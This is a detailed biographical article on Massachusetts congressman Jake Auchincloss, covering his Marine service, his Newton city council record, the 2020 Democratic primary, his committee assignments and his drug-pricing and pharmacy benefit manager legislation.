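# Jake Auchincloss: career from Marine officer and Newton city councilor to Massachusetts congressman

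## Education, Marine Corps service and work in business

Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, has represented Massachusetts's 4th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2021 and won a fourth term in November 2026. Before Congress, he served as a Marine officer, developed products for a startup and an insurer, and sat on the city council of Newton, the Boston suburb where he grew up. His best-known technology bills concern Section 230 and deepfakes. Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which online platforms are generally not liable for what their users post. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person made or altered with AI.

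### Newton and Harvard

Auchincloss is the son of a surgeon and a scientist. He was born in Boston on January 29, 1988, according to the Biographical Directory of Congress entry reprinted in Voteview's *AUCHINCLOSS, Jake (1988-)*. His campaign says he was "born and raised" in Newton, a loose description of a childhood there.

He graduated from Newton North High School in 2006 and from Harvard in 2010. The official directory confirms both years but lists the Harvard degree as an A.B. with no subject, and other biographies differ on what the subject was. Ballotpedia's *Jake Auchincloss* and the Massachusetts Municipal Association list government and economics. The campaign's timeline lists government alone, cum laude, with a secondary concentration in Spanish, while a biography that MIT ran for a campus event lists only economics. Government is well supported, since Harvard's Department of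 Government includes him in its class of 2010. He evidently studied economics too, but it is unclear whether it was formally half of the degree.

As a student, Auchincloss interned for Deval Patrick, then the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, according to Boston.com's *Jake Auchincloss says he's an 'Obama-Baker' voter* (2020).

### The Marine Corps

Auchincloss was 13 and editing his middle-school newspaper on September 11, 2001. In a 2020 candidate survey for Ballotpedia, he said the experience later informed his decision to join the Marines. In Westwood Minute's *Getting to Know Representative Jake Auchincloss* (2021), he instead emphasized his family's practice of medicine and research as forms of public service, and said he had wanted to serve in uniform.

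He earned his commission in 2010 through Officer Candidates School at Quantico, Virginia, and then did his infantry training there. He later took a Marine reconnaissance course in California. He also attended a school in Maine that teaches troops to evade capture and resist interrogation, and a parachute course in Georgia, which he finished as an honor graduate. The list of courses comes from biographical summaries. The official directory gives only his years of service, 2010 to 2015.

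His first command was an infantry platoon, which he led in 2012 in Helmand, a province in southern Afghanistan that was one of the most violent of the war. New Politics' *Jake Auchincloss* puts the platoon at 30 Marines, and VoteVets' *Congressman Jake Auchincloss* says it patrolled villages that the Taliban contested. Neither source is disinterested, since New Politics recruits veterans to run for office and VoteVets, a group of progressive veterans, endorsed him in 2020. *Rep.-elect Jake Auchincloss (D-Mass.-04)*, a short profile by John Kruzel for The Hill, also says he commanded a platoon in Helmand. Nobody seems to dispute these accounts, but the details probably all came from Auchincloss.

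Accounts of his second command, in Panama in 2014, differ. His campaign and MIT's event biography both say he commanded "special operations in Panama". New Politics places him in a special operations unit, and Kruzel wrote of a "special forces contingent". The Massachusetts Municipal Association describes a reconnaissance team, and *Rep. Jake Auchincloss*, a profile from Serve America PAC, a political committee that backed him, describes a reconnaissance unit. VoteVets uses both descriptions, referring to special operations in one paragraph and the Marines' "elite reconnaissance branch" in the next.

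"Reconnaissance" is the accurate term for Auchincloss's service. US special operations forces are the units assigned to Special Operations Command, which has had a Marine Corps component since 2006. "Special Forces" is a narrower term, the proper name of the Army's Green Berets. Marine reconnaissance units belong to neither group. They scout for ordinary Marine formations and answer to Marine commanders, but civilians easily confuse them with special operations forces because their training is demanding and includes parachuting. In August 2020, Auchincloss told Boston.com that he was a "former infantry and reconnaissance officer" (*4th District candidate Jake Auchincloss, a Marine veteran, thinks the Pentagon budget*, 2020). The confusion may also have arisen innocently because his Marines worked in Panama alongside Colombian special operations troops.

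The mission was to train Panama's Public Forces, the police, border and coastal services that the country, which has no army, relies on to stop drug shipments passing through. The Marines and the Colombians taught these forces interdiction tactics, and Auchincloss drew on his college Spanish. New Politics describes the mission as a 60-man counter-narcotics operation under his command. A Marine reconnaissance platoon normally has fewer than 60 members, so the figure may include attached Marines or partner troops. VoteVets calls the mission successful but does not say by what measure.

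It is unclear whether his active duty was continuous. The directory's dates of 2010 to 2015 and Kruzel's "five years of service" suggest that it was. But New Politics says he was home in late 2013, and the Obama-Baker article cites Federal Election Commission records that put him on the Massachusetts Republican Party's payroll from November 2013 to January 2014. His campaign explained that he then took a more temporary job with a consulting firm because he had learned that winter that he would deploy to Panama in the spring. The Defense Department bars active-duty troops from working for partisan campaigns, so he most likely left full-time duty in late 2013, returned to it for Panama, and ended his active service by 2015. The campaign's timeline does not settle the matter, because it jumps from Afghanistan in 2012 to Panama in 2014.

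He left active duty as a captain and stayed in the Individual Ready Reserve, whose trained members do not drill with a unit but can be recalled to duty. His promotion to major took effect on September 1, 2020, the day of his congressional primary. Boston.com had reported the date in advance, and the Massachusetts Municipal Association noted the new rank later that year. Older profiles still list him as a captain.

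### The lesson of Afghanistan

In January 2020, days after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the Boston public radio station WBUR published an essay by Auchincloss titled "I Fought In Afghanistan. The Last Thing We Need Is Another 'Forever War'". He was already running for Congress, as WBUR disclosed in its contributor note, *Jake Auchincloss*, so the essay served his campaign as well as being a veteran's testimony.

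VoteVets, which supported Auchincloss, later said he had seen the "futility" of the forever wars and would help to end them. His campaign now makes the milder claim that he saw their "mistakes" and is working to prevent new ones.

In August 2020 he turned the lesson into a nine-page foreign policy plan. He wanted to cut the $740 billion Pentagon budget by at least 10 percent and spend the savings on health care, transportation and education. He also wanted Congress to repeal the 2001 and 2002 Authorizations for Use of Military Force, the legal basis for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He wrote that they were not good policy "in the hands of any president", because they let the executive fight without going back to Congress for approval. The plan gave priority to naval and air power, cyber capabilities and special operations forces. Boston.com's reporter suggested that the plan might help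 him with left-leaning voters after weeks of attacks from more progressive rivals.

In September 2020, Auchincloss said on Boston Public Radio that veterans in Congress bring "a healthy skepticism of war", according to WGBH's *Less Than 20% of Congress Has Served in the Military* (2020). About two months into his first term, he was more modest about his own service. In *Biden, COVID, and Congress in 2021*, an interview for the Brown Political Review, Miles Munkacy asked him about the planned withdrawal from Afghanistan. He replied that being a veteran gave him no "special standing" on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that anyone who had done the homework could see the failure. He said the United States had spent $6.4 trillion on the two wars over 20 years and was now negotiating a deal with the Taliban that was likely to be worse than the one available six weeks after September 11.

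The two answers can just about be reconciled, because service may lead someone to doubt a war sooner without making those doubts better founded. The later argument is still stronger, since a reader can check it without having been to Helmand.

### MIT, Barkly and Liberty Mutual

Auchincloss seems to have become interested in cities while he was still a Marine. His campaign says he wrote for Harvard about urban planning in Panama City while stationed in the Canal Zone, an old name for the strip along the canal that the United States once governed. The claim rests on his word, since VoteVets and the Jewish Virtual Library repeat it almost verbatim without giving a title, a date or any indication of what he argued.

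The claim is plausible, though. New Politics lists him as a research associate at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, where he wrote about best practices in local government. He also had an author page at Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard site about how cities use data, which would have been a likely place to publish such a piece. In the same period he joined a committee on better government that advised Charlie Baker, the incoming Republican governor.

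He earned an MBA from the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2016, according to the Biographical Directory. His campaign and other biographies list finance as his specialization. At MIT he was also a managing director of the $100K Entrepreneurship Competition, a student-run contest in which teams compete for prize money to start a company.

He next worked as a product manager at a cybersecurity startup. Most of his biographies don't name it, but the Massachusetts Municipal Association identifies it as Barkly, a Boston company that sold endpoint protection, software that runs on each of a business's computers to block malicious programs. New Politics instead describes him as a partner at "a successful Boston start-up", which it doesn't name. This may have been Barkly, though "partner" would be an odd title for a product manager, or another firm that his later biographies omit.

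From there he went to Liberty Mutual, the Boston insurance company, as a senior manager for new products at Solaria Labs, its innovation unit, where he worked on housing and transportation. VoteVets says his favorite project was "kickstarting" the development of insurance for cyclists and e-scooter riders. Car insurance is designed for cars, so someone who knocks down a pedestrian with a rented scooter may find that no policy covers it. VoteVets does not say that Liberty Mutual ever sold the product.

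MIT's event biography describes Auchincloss as "running product development" at both companies, which probably overstates his roles as a product manager at one and a senior manager in a lab at the other. In the Ballotpedia survey, he wrote that he had managed teams at both, which fits the job titles better. The Biographical Directory describes his business career only as "business professional", and his campaign lists the jobs in order, cybersecurity first, without dates.

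For much of this time he also served on the Newton City Council, working nights and weekends, after winning a seat in November 2015. He told Westwood Minute that he had been "perfectly happy" with that arrangement when Joe Kennedy III gave up the district's House seat.

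## Newton City Council and the 2020 election

### Party registration

Auchincloss belonged to no party when he won his first election, to the Newton city council, in November 2015. Some accounts wrongly call him a Republican councilor. *Jake Auchincloss says he's an 'Obama-Baker' voter* gives the dates from the Newton clerk's records. He was originally a registered Democrat, switched to the Republican Party in late 2013 and left it in April 2014, the spring he deployed to Panama. For the next year and a half he was "unenrolled", the Massachusetts term for an independent. He rejoined the Democrats in November 2015, days after the city election.

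Auchincloss said he had registered as a Republican to work on Charlie Baker's 2014 campaign for governor. His critics could also point to other ties to the party. In the fall of 2014, after leaving the party, he voted in its primary, which Massachusetts allows unenrolled voters to do. That October he gave $500 to Lew Evangelidis, the sheriff of Worcester County and a former Republican legislator with a history of opposing gay marriage. His campaign later said that he donated at an event with Baker colleagues, had not vetted the donation properly and would not have made it had he known more about Evangelidis. Dynamic Solutions, the consulting firm he joined in early 2014, also took payments from other Republican campaigns, but his campaign said he did only field work for Baker there.

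In 2020 Auchincloss described himself as "a lifelong Democratic voter" who had seen in Baker a pragmatist guided by science. His claim about his voting can't be literally true, given the 2014 primary. Citing Baker's record made political sense, since a MassINC poll that summer found that 91 percent of Massachusetts Democrats approved of the governor's handling of the pandemic. Auchincloss had also publicly criticized Baker, calling on him in a 2016 open letter to endorse Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump.

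Jesse Mermell, who became Auchincloss's closest rival for Congress, called him a "Republican operative". The description was fair for parts of 2013 and 2014 but misleading about the years since.

### Three terms on the council

Auchincloss was elected in 2015 to Newton's Board of Aldermen, as the city council was then called. Voters citywide chose among four candidates for two at-large seats from Ward 2. He campaigned on full-day kindergarten and more pre-K. According to the City of Newton results, Susan Albright finished first with 5,390 votes and Auchincloss second with 4,816. Marcia Johnson, the incumbent he unseated, finished 469 votes behind him with 4,347. He later said his campaign had knocked on 14,000 doors, in an election in which 11,100 people voted.

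His next two races were easier. In 2017 he and Albright kept their seats against a single challenger, Braden Houston. Auchincloss received 10,587 votes to Houston's 5,415, according to unofficial results posted on the Newton blog Village 14 (Roche, 2017). His campaign says he "topped the ticket" in 2019. He had announced his run for Congress on October 2, about a month before that year's city election.

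In a guest column for Village 14 during the 2017 race, Auchincloss wrote that he made decisions "empirically, not emotionally". He gave road repair as an example. A technology company had helped the city rank every stretch of road by condition and level of use, and he promised to hold the city to that ranking instead of seeking exceptions for the loudest residents.

The column also covers two of his more contested positions. He had helped put the Welcoming City ordinance on the council's agenda. Such ordinances limit a city's role in federal immigration enforcement, and opponents often call them sanctuary laws. He argued that the measure was constitutional and that similar policies had a record of improving relations between police and residents. He had also voted for Washington Place, a development in his own ward, a vote that he said "earned me a challenger who is opposed to housing".

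Housing was Auchincloss's most consistent cause on the council. He sat on the Land Use Committee, which reviews development proposals, and supported an ordinance on accessory apartments, small units that homeowners add to their property. After the 2019 election, he wrote in his newsletter that voters across the city supported redevelopment or were neutral about it, while people living near big projects "push back hard" (Reibman et al., village14, 2020).

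As chair of the Transportation and Public Safety Committee, Auchincloss opposed cheap parking. In October 2019 the council authorized variable meter prices of up to $3.75 an hour. Roche (2019) described the decision as climate policy and named Auchincloss and Andreae Downs as the councilors who had argued hardest against underpriced parking. Auchincloss also voted against a pay raise for the city's elected officials.

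In the comments under Auchincloss's 2017 column, parents complained that Ward 2's councilors had let the rebuilding of the Cabot elementary school slip by several months. Auchincloss replied, incorrectly, that the completion date had always been September 2019. Readers then produced a city schedule that had the school opening in January 2019. A school committee member said that the earlier date had been unrealistic and that the councilors weren't to blame, but he agreed that the date had changed.

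Half of the other 22 councilors endorsed Auchincloss for Congress. Ruth Goldman, who chaired the school committee, called him "a persistent progressive force" on housing, education, transportation and immigration. His council votes on housing and immigration mostly support that description, and they are better evidence of his politics than his few months as a registered Republican.

### The open seat and the money

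Joe Kennedy III gave up his 4th district House seat to challenge Senator Ed Markey in the 2020 Democratic primary. He lost, and WGBH (2020) noted that no member of his family had previously lost a congressional race in Massachusetts. No Republican had held the 4th district since 1947, so the winner of its Democratic primary would almost certainly go to Congress. Nine Democrats got onto the ballot.

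By January 2020, Auchincloss had raised more than $609,000, compared with $351,000 for Mermell, a former Brookline official and aide to Governor Deval Patrick. By June 30, Alan Khazei, a co-founder of the service organization City Year, had passed him. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts' 4th Congressional District election, 2020 (September 1 Democratic primary)* lists totals as of that date of $1.62 million for Khazei, $1.39 million for Auchincloss and $834,317 for Mermell. By mid-August, Auchincloss had put $150,000 of his own money into his campaign, and Ihssane Leckey, a former Wall Street regulator running as a democratic socialist, had put $1 million into hers. By August, Auchincloss had also been dropped from two environmental pledges over contributions he had accepted.

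A super PAC called Experienced Leadership Matters also supported him. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The group raised $575,000, according to HuffPost, and its largest donor was Auchincloss's mother, Laurie Glimcher, who gave $105,000. His parents' money mattered most at the start. In July the group reported raising nearly $90,000, almost half of it from them.

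ProPublica's *Experienced Leadership Matters Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $532,621 in spending between July 29 and August 28, all of it supporting Auchincloss. About $379,000 went to television time. Ballotpedia gives a lower total of $420,852, taken from the campaign finance site OpenSecrets. The difference almost exactly equals the super PAC's payments after August 13, so the lower figure probably predates them.

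Outside groups also spent against Auchincloss. One of them, Women Vote!, spent $485,972 opposing him and Khazei. It is an affiliate of EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women who support abortion rights. In August Auchincloss complained of "a quarter million dollars worth of dark money" behind attacks on him, most likely referring to this group.

Auchincloss called for campaign finance reform while benefiting from a super PAC that his parents helped to fund. Bina Venkataraman, the editorial page editor of the Boston Globe, asked him about this in a public interview that month. He answered that the system was broken but that "we all have to play by the same set of rules". When the super PAC came up again in 2021, during a dispute over drug prices, his spokesman said that Auchincloss had not started it, could not legally coordinate with it and wanted to overturn *Citizens United*, the Supreme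 Court decision that opened the way for such groups. There is no evidence of coordination, but his answer to Venkataraman doesn't really resolve the inconsistency, because the rules did not require his parents to give and he could have publicly asked for the spending to stop.

### The Globe endorsement and his earlier statements

The Globe endorsed Auchincloss on July 31, citing affordable housing and racial and economic justice among its main reasons. A Facebook post he had written in 2010 resurfaced the same day. Readers, rivals and Newton residents objected so strongly that Venkataraman, the Globe's editorial page editor, announced four days later that she would question him in public. She interviewed him over Zoom on August 10, having already said the endorsement would stand. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts politics site, found her "far more skeptical inquisitor than cheerleading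 booster". Meanwhile, Shirley Leung, a Globe columnist and former interim editorial page editor, wrote a column endorsing his rival Mermell and attacking the board's choice.

Auchincloss wrote the 2010 post after pastors in Florida had threatened to burn copies of the Quran and a group of Pakistani lawyers had burned an American flag. He linked to an article about the lawyers and wrote, "So we can't burn their book, but they can burn our flag?" Becky Grossman, a fellow Newton councilor who was also running, called the comment "inexcusable". Auchincloss at first said only that he had been sarcastic. On August 5 he issued a formal apology, quoted in Shafaqna's *Massachusetts politician apologizes for post about burning Quran*. In it he acknowledged "tone-deaf social media posts that could cause offense to Indigenous and Muslim communities" and said he was sorry for them.

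He went further five days later. Jewish Insider's *Auchincloss defends himself amid renewed scrutiny of past statements* (2020) reports that he told Venkataraman he was "surprised and embarrassed" by the post, opposed burning either scripture or the flag, and had changed through working with Muslims in Afghanistan. He also said he had been trying to make a point about free expression. Venkataraman seemed to doubt that, and the post reads more like a complaint about a double standard.

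The apology to Indigenous communities was for a 2016 post in which he said Cambridge was "taking PC too far" by replacing Columbus Day with Indigenous Peoples' Day. He told Venkataraman that he had since read much more about Columbus and changed his mind. By then he had cosponsored a resolution to make the same change in Newton.

In 2016, students waved a Confederate flag while driving through the parking lot of Newton North, Auchincloss's old high school. He condemned the flag as a symbol of bigotry but urged the superintendent not to punish the students, and he compared displaying it to displaying a gay pride flag or a Black Lives Matter banner. He defended this position for years. In his 2017 column, he cited the episode as proof of good judgment, writing that the First Amendment "is most important when it's least popular".

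In 2020 he said that he regretted his response. CommonWealth Beacon reported that he wished he had condemned the flag more clearly, and that he would not claim to have "fully figured out that right balance" between condemning hate speech and protecting it. He did not say that the school should have disciplined the students. The law supported his position less clearly than the column implied. Public schools may restrict student expression that they reasonably expect to cause substantial disruption, and federal appeals courts have upheld bans on Confederate flags on that ground.

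He took a different position on the movement to boycott Israel, which he called a "targeted campaign of harassment", though he said he supported the right to criticize Israel. In Jewish Insider's *As some rivals consolidate, Jake Auchincloss embraces frontrunner status* (2020), he rejected the argument that laws against the movement inherently violate free speech, and compared them with other laws that protect vulnerable communities. This could be consistent with his view on Newton North, but a critic might reasonably ask why he gave less weight to protecting vulnerable people there.

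Critics also brought up his council vote against a symbolic 1 percent cut to Newton's police budget. His August 5 apology for social media posts did not cover that vote. When Venkataraman raised readers' doubts about his engagement with communities of color, he replied that he had taken part in conversations about racism throughout his time in city government and had the backing of local civil rights advocates. In that reply, he defended his general record but did not explain the vote.

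### Winning with 22 percent

The candidates differed on health care. In an August debate, Mermell and Leckey supported Medicare for All, which would put everyone on a single public insurance plan. Auchincloss and Khazei wanted to keep the Affordable Care Act and add a public insurance option. Grossman supported a public option first and Medicare for All eventually. Most of the field was competing for progressive voters, and Auchincloss was largely alone in running as a moderate.

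Dave Cavell, a former White House speechwriter, and Chris Zannetos, a technology entrepreneur, saw the danger for progressives, dropped out in the last weeks, and endorsed Mermell. Cavell said he didn't want to split the liberal vote and let Auchincloss win. Both names stayed on the ballot, and Massachusetts had sent all voters applications to vote by mail, so some people may have voted before the withdrawals.

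The September 1 primary was close, and the count was slow. Franklin had mistakenly left about 3,000 early ballots in a vault, and Newton had not counted about 700 that arrived in a drop box late on primary day. The state's top election official, William Galvin, went to court so the towns could keep counting. The last results came in around 1:30 a.m. on September 4. Mermell conceded later that morning and did not seek a recount.

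These are the final figures, with a total of 157,838 votes once 242 write-ins and other votes are included:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jake Auchincloss | 35,361 | 22.4% |
| Jesse Mermell | 33,216 | 21.0% |
| Becky Grossman | 28,578 | 18.1% |
| Natalia Linos | 18,364 | 11.6% |
| Ihssane Leckey | 17,539 | 11.1% |
| Alan Khazei | 14,440 | 9.1% |
| Chris Zannetos (withdrawn) | 5,135 | 3.3% |
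| Dave Cavell (withdrawn) | 2,498 | 1.6% |
| Ben Sigel | 2,465 | 1.6% |

Massachusetts primaries have no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes wins, however small the share. Auchincloss became the nominee although more than three quarters of voters had chosen someone else. He beat Mermell by 2,145 votes, while the two candidates who had withdrawn drew 7,633 between them. If those 7,633 voters had all chosen between Auchincloss and Mermell, she would have needed about 64 percent of them to win. She would also have won if about one in eight of those who voted for Linos, an epidemiologist who competed with her for progressives, had voted for her instead.

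The divided field therefore quite likely kept Mermell from winning the nomination. Common Dreams (2020), a progressive news site, and the nonpartisan Cook Political Report both explained the result this way. But the totals can't show that she would have beaten Auchincloss one on one. Khazei's voters had chosen a candidate close to Auchincloss on health care, and nobody knows how Grossman's 28,578 voters would have split. Ranked-choice voting would have settled the question, because it eliminates the weakest candidates in turn and transfers their ballots to the voters' next choices. That November, Massachusetts voters rejected a ballot proposal to use it in congressional primaries from 2022.

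Auchincloss's support was also geographically broad, though he won only 22 percent of the vote. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2020 U.S. House Democratic Primary* shows him first in 25 of the district's 34 cities and towns. Mermell won six, mostly wealthy suburbs, including Newton. Much of her vote came from her hometown, Brookline, where she beat him by 5,094 votes, but he led her by 7,239 in the rest of the district. Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist at Tufts University, told CommonWealth Beacon that Auchincloss's moderate image and Marine service probably appealed to blue-collar communities such as Fall River and Taunton.

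After Mermell conceded, Auchincloss said it was time to drop the idea that he was the centrist in a field of progressives. He called himself a "pragmatic progressive," citing his support for carbon pricing, an assault weapons ban and free public transit, CommonWealth Beacon (2020) reported. Those positions were progressive, but on health care he had been to the right of most of his main rivals, and he probably could not have won without the voters who liked him for that. Mermell did not endorse him that day.

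### The general election

The Republican nominee was Julie Hall, a retired Air Force colonel and former Attleboro city councilor. Governor Charlie Baker, also a Republican, would not commit to supporting her over Auchincloss, his former campaign aide, according to WBSM's *Baker Not Ready to Pick Between Hall and Auchincloss*. The Heights (2020), Boston College's student newspaper, reported that Kennedy, former governor Michael Dukakis and all but three of Newton's councilors backed Auchincloss.

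Auchincloss won on November 3 with 251,102 votes to Hall's 160,474, or 60.8 percent to 38.9 percent. His margin of about 22 points was well below Joe Biden's margin of about 31 points in the district.

In the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2020 U.S. House General Election* figures, Hall came first in 12 towns, 11 of which Auchincloss had won in the September primary. Newton and Brookline, which had both preferred Mermell in the primary, supplied more than half of Auchincloss's winning margin. He took office on January 3, 2021.

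## Committee seats and work in Congress

The House sends nearly every bill to a committee first, and most bills go no further. Committee members question witnesses at hearings, offer amendments at meetings called markups, and vote on whether to send bills to the full House. A seat also gives a member bargaining power, since colleagues need votes for their own bills. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing. Auchincloss spent his first two years in the majority and the next four in the minority.

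### Assignments since 2021

| Congress | Committees | Posts and subcommittees |
|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2022) | Financial Services; Transportation and Infrastructure | Vice chair of Financial Services; vice chair of the Coast Guard and Maritime Transportation subcommittee |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Transportation and Infrastructure; Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Co-chair of the select committee's fentanyl working group |
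| 119th (2025–2026) | Energy and Commerce | Health, Energy and Environment subcommittees |

The official directory on govinfo (2022), the federal government's publishing site, lists both of his first-term committees. Transportation and Infrastructure suited his background best, since he had chaired Newton's transportation committee and worked on transportation at Liberty Mutual. In his office's *Auchincloss Appointed to Transportation and Infrastructure Committee* (2021), he promised to continue the work he had done on the city council and in the private sector.

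Democrats on the Financial Services Committee elected Auchincloss vice chair of the full committee in May 2021, according to his office's *Waters Announces Auchincloss as Financial Services Committee Vice Chair* (2021). His election was a sign of favor for a member in his fifth month, though a vice chair mostly presides when the chair is away.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, appointed Auchincloss to the new China committee on February 1, 2023. Auchincloss argued in his office's *Auchincloss Appointed to Select Committee on China* (2023) that the best response to Chinese competition was to strengthen freedom, democracy and science at home. The committee had less power than the standing committees. The South China Morning Post reported that it could hold public hearings but could not make or amend laws, and had to send its recommendations to those committees. In June 2024 Auchincloss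 became co-chair of its working group on China's role in the fentanyl trade, with Dan Newhouse, a Washington Republican.

He was no longer on the committee in February 2025, when *Leader Jeffries Announces Appointments to the Select Committee on Strategic Competition* (2025) listed its Democratic members. It is unclear why. His new seat on Energy and Commerce did not bar him from staying, because Kathy Castor of Florida served on both committees.

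### What the Energy and Commerce seat covers

In January 2025, Auchincloss was one of seven Democrats who joined Energy and Commerce, one of the most sought-after committees in the House. *Congressman Auchincloss Appointed to Energy & Commerce* (2025), a press release from his office, lists technology among the committee's subjects, but his statement in it was entirely about health care. He said he was "focused on lowering the cost of health care" and wanted to "rein in the middlemen of corporate healthcare".

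His subcommittees fit those priorities but are a poor fit for his technology bills. The full committee handles bills that amend Section 230, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) resolution dividing up its work assigns "Internet and interactive computer service liability protection" to the Communications and Technology subcommittee. It assigns consumer protection, consumer privacy, product liability and the Federal Trade Commission to the Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade subcommittee. Auchincloss sits on neither subcommittee.

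He can amend and vote on a Section 230 bill only once it reaches the full committee. A subcommittee often holds the first hearing and markup, and much of the bargaining over the text happens there. Committee members who are not on the subcommittee can usually sit in and ask questions but cannot vote, so he depends on colleagues to move his technology bills through the early stages.

His subcommittees handle some technology issues. Health covers medical devices and the privacy and security of health records. Energy covers power generation, utilities and electricity rates, which affect how data centers get their power and who pays for it. Environment deals with technology the least, though it oversees cybersecurity at industrial plants.

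His office's *Committees And Caucuses* page lists the same three subcommittees, and there is no sign that his assignments changed during 2026.

### The dispute over H.R. 3

Auchincloss's longest legislative record is on drug pricing, which first put him at odds with his own party. H.R. 3, a priority of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, would have let the government negotiate the prices of some drugs for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. No negotiated price could have exceeded 120 percent of the average in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. A company that insisted on a higher price would have lost the excess to a tax, and private insurers could have used the negotiated prices too.

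On May 3, 2021, Auchincloss and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, led a letter to Pelosi that raised concerns about the bill and called for a bipartisan alternative. Ten Democrats signed it, which mattered because the party's majority was small. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, praised the signers in *Some House Democrats Warn of Prescription Drug Proposals That Would Harm Patients*.

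Auchincloss explained his objections that month in The Uprising's *Rep. Jake Auchincloss On The Fight Over Nancy Pelosi's 'Pet Project'*. He mainly opposed the link to foreign prices. He argued that investors fund a drug many years before it can earn anything, and that they would hold back if its eventual price depended on decisions by foreign governments. He predicted delays in treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and said the bill would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs in Massachusetts and as many as a million nationwide.

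As an alternative, he proposed doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health, so that the public would pay for more of the basic research while private investors paid for development. He also proposed curbing patent abuse, creating a public purchasing pool for drugs, and basing patients' copays on a drug's net price, after discounts, instead of its list price. He argued that targeting out-of-pocket costs would bring insurers and other middlemen into the negotiations, whereas H.R. 3 dealt only with manufacturers.

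Two academics who study drug policy told HuffPost they had heard these warnings before. Rena Conti of Boston University saw "very limited daylight, if any" between Auchincloss's position and the drug industry's. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School called the industry's argument about innovation a "scare tactic". They pointed out that many drugs begin with federally funded research, and H.R. 3 would have increased that funding. Germany regulates prices more strictly than the United States and still produced BioNTech, which helped develop Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Conti herself had opposed government negotiation of drug prices until her research persuaded her that nothing else would lower costs.

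His office answered with two studies, both with ties to the industry. In one, a consultancy funded partly by the drug lobby PhRMA estimated that the number of products small biotech companies brought to market would fall from 64 to eight. The other was a simulation in which graduate students pitched drugs to investors under H.R. 3's rules. One sponsor was the investment firm RA Capital, whose founding partner judged the exercise and was a donor to Auchincloss.

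The Congressional Budget Office, which had no stake in the result, expected a much smaller effect: eight fewer new drugs over the first decade, against $456 billion in savings for the government. That figure for new drugs probably understates the long-run loss because drugs take so long to develop, but it is still hard to reconcile with his more dramatic predictions. He was right that price limits would discourage some investment, but he seems to have greatly exaggerated how much.

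Donations from the drug industry added to the criticism. HuffPost counted $94,800 in contributions to his 2020 campaign from drug executives, investors and other industry insiders, separate from the super PAC that his mother, then a GlaxoSmithKline board member, had helped fund. His spokesman, Matt Corridoni, replied that "donations do not impact his views" and cited his record of always voting with the Democratic caucus. Many of these companies are in or near his district, so he had reasons to defend them regardless of the donations. The donations are a conflict of interest, but they don't show why he took the position.

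In late May the advocacy group Social Security Works had a truck drive a billboard around the district for a week, accusing Auchincloss of blocking lower drug prices. By early June he had promised to vote for H.R. 3 whatever its final form, and on June 25 he became a co-sponsor. The group took credit, but Corridoni denied that the billboard had played any part and said that Auchincloss had always intended to help pass a bill. That is partly true, since Auchincloss had told The Uprising in May that Democrats would pass drug legislation. But he had not said then that he would accept the foreign price ceiling, and the timing suggests that pressure from his party or from voters had some effect.

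Peters and two other signers of the letter, Kurt Schrader and Kathleen Rice, were able to block the drug pricing provisions in the Energy and Commerce Committee because they had seats on it. They voted against the provisions in September 2021, and the measure failed in a 29–29 tie. Auchincloss was not yet on the committee, so he could not vote on the provisions there.

Congress passed a narrower form of Medicare negotiation in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, without the foreign price ceiling. Auchincloss had wrongly thought drug reform would need Republican votes, but he got the change he most wanted. He has since embraced the negotiation program, according to BioCentury's *From PBMs to Biosecure, a conversation with Rep. Auchincloss*.

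### The Pharmacists Fight Back Act

Auchincloss then turned to pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen he had wanted to involve in 2021. They run drug coverage for insurers and employers, which includes negotiating discounts with manufacturers, influencing which drugs a plan covers and paying pharmacies. The largest belong to conglomerates that also own pharmacies, so the same company may both set the payment for a prescription and receive it.

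In July 2024 he introduced the Pharmacists Fight Back Act with Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican and pharmacist. According to his office's *Auchincloss Introduces Bipartisan Pharmacists Fight Back Act* (2024), the bill targeted "spread pricing", in which a benefit manager charges a health plan more for a drug than it pays the pharmacy and keeps the difference. The bill would base payments to pharmacies in federal health programs on a national average of what pharmacies pay for each drug. It would also bar benefit managers from steering patients to pharmacies they own or shutting competitors out of their networks.

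Independent pharmacists would gain from these rules, and their lobby, the National Community Pharmacists Association, called his appointment to Energy and Commerce "a victory for independent pharmacy" (NCPA, 2025). Most of the supporters quoted in his press release also came from pharmacy groups. More open pricing could save patients and taxpayers money, but some of the savings would probably go to pharmacies as higher payments.

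Auchincloss and Harshbarger introduced a new version on December 11, 2025, limited to Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The govinfo record of the *Pharmacists Fight Back in Medicare and Medicaid Act* (2025) lists 21 cosponsors, six of them Republicans. They include Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley on the left, Republican Oversight Committee chair James Comer, and Peters, Auchincloss's ally in the H.R. 3 dispute. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and this time Auchincloss had a seat on one of them.

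Congress enacted a different set of rules for pharmacy benefit managers in a spending law signed on February 3, 2026. AJMC's *New Legislation Aims to Address Transparency in PBMs as First Major Step* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in 2028 and that experts saw them as only a first step. Auchincloss called the rules "modest but meaningful".

In May 2026, Auchincloss joined Harshbarger and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley to reintroduce the Patients Before Monopolies Act, which would bar any company that owns an insurer or pharmacy benefit manager from also owning pharmacies. According to his office's *Auchincloss, Warren, Harshbarger, Hawley Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2026), owners would have a year to sell their pharmacies. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties could sue companies that missed the deadline, and private parties could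 win triple damages.

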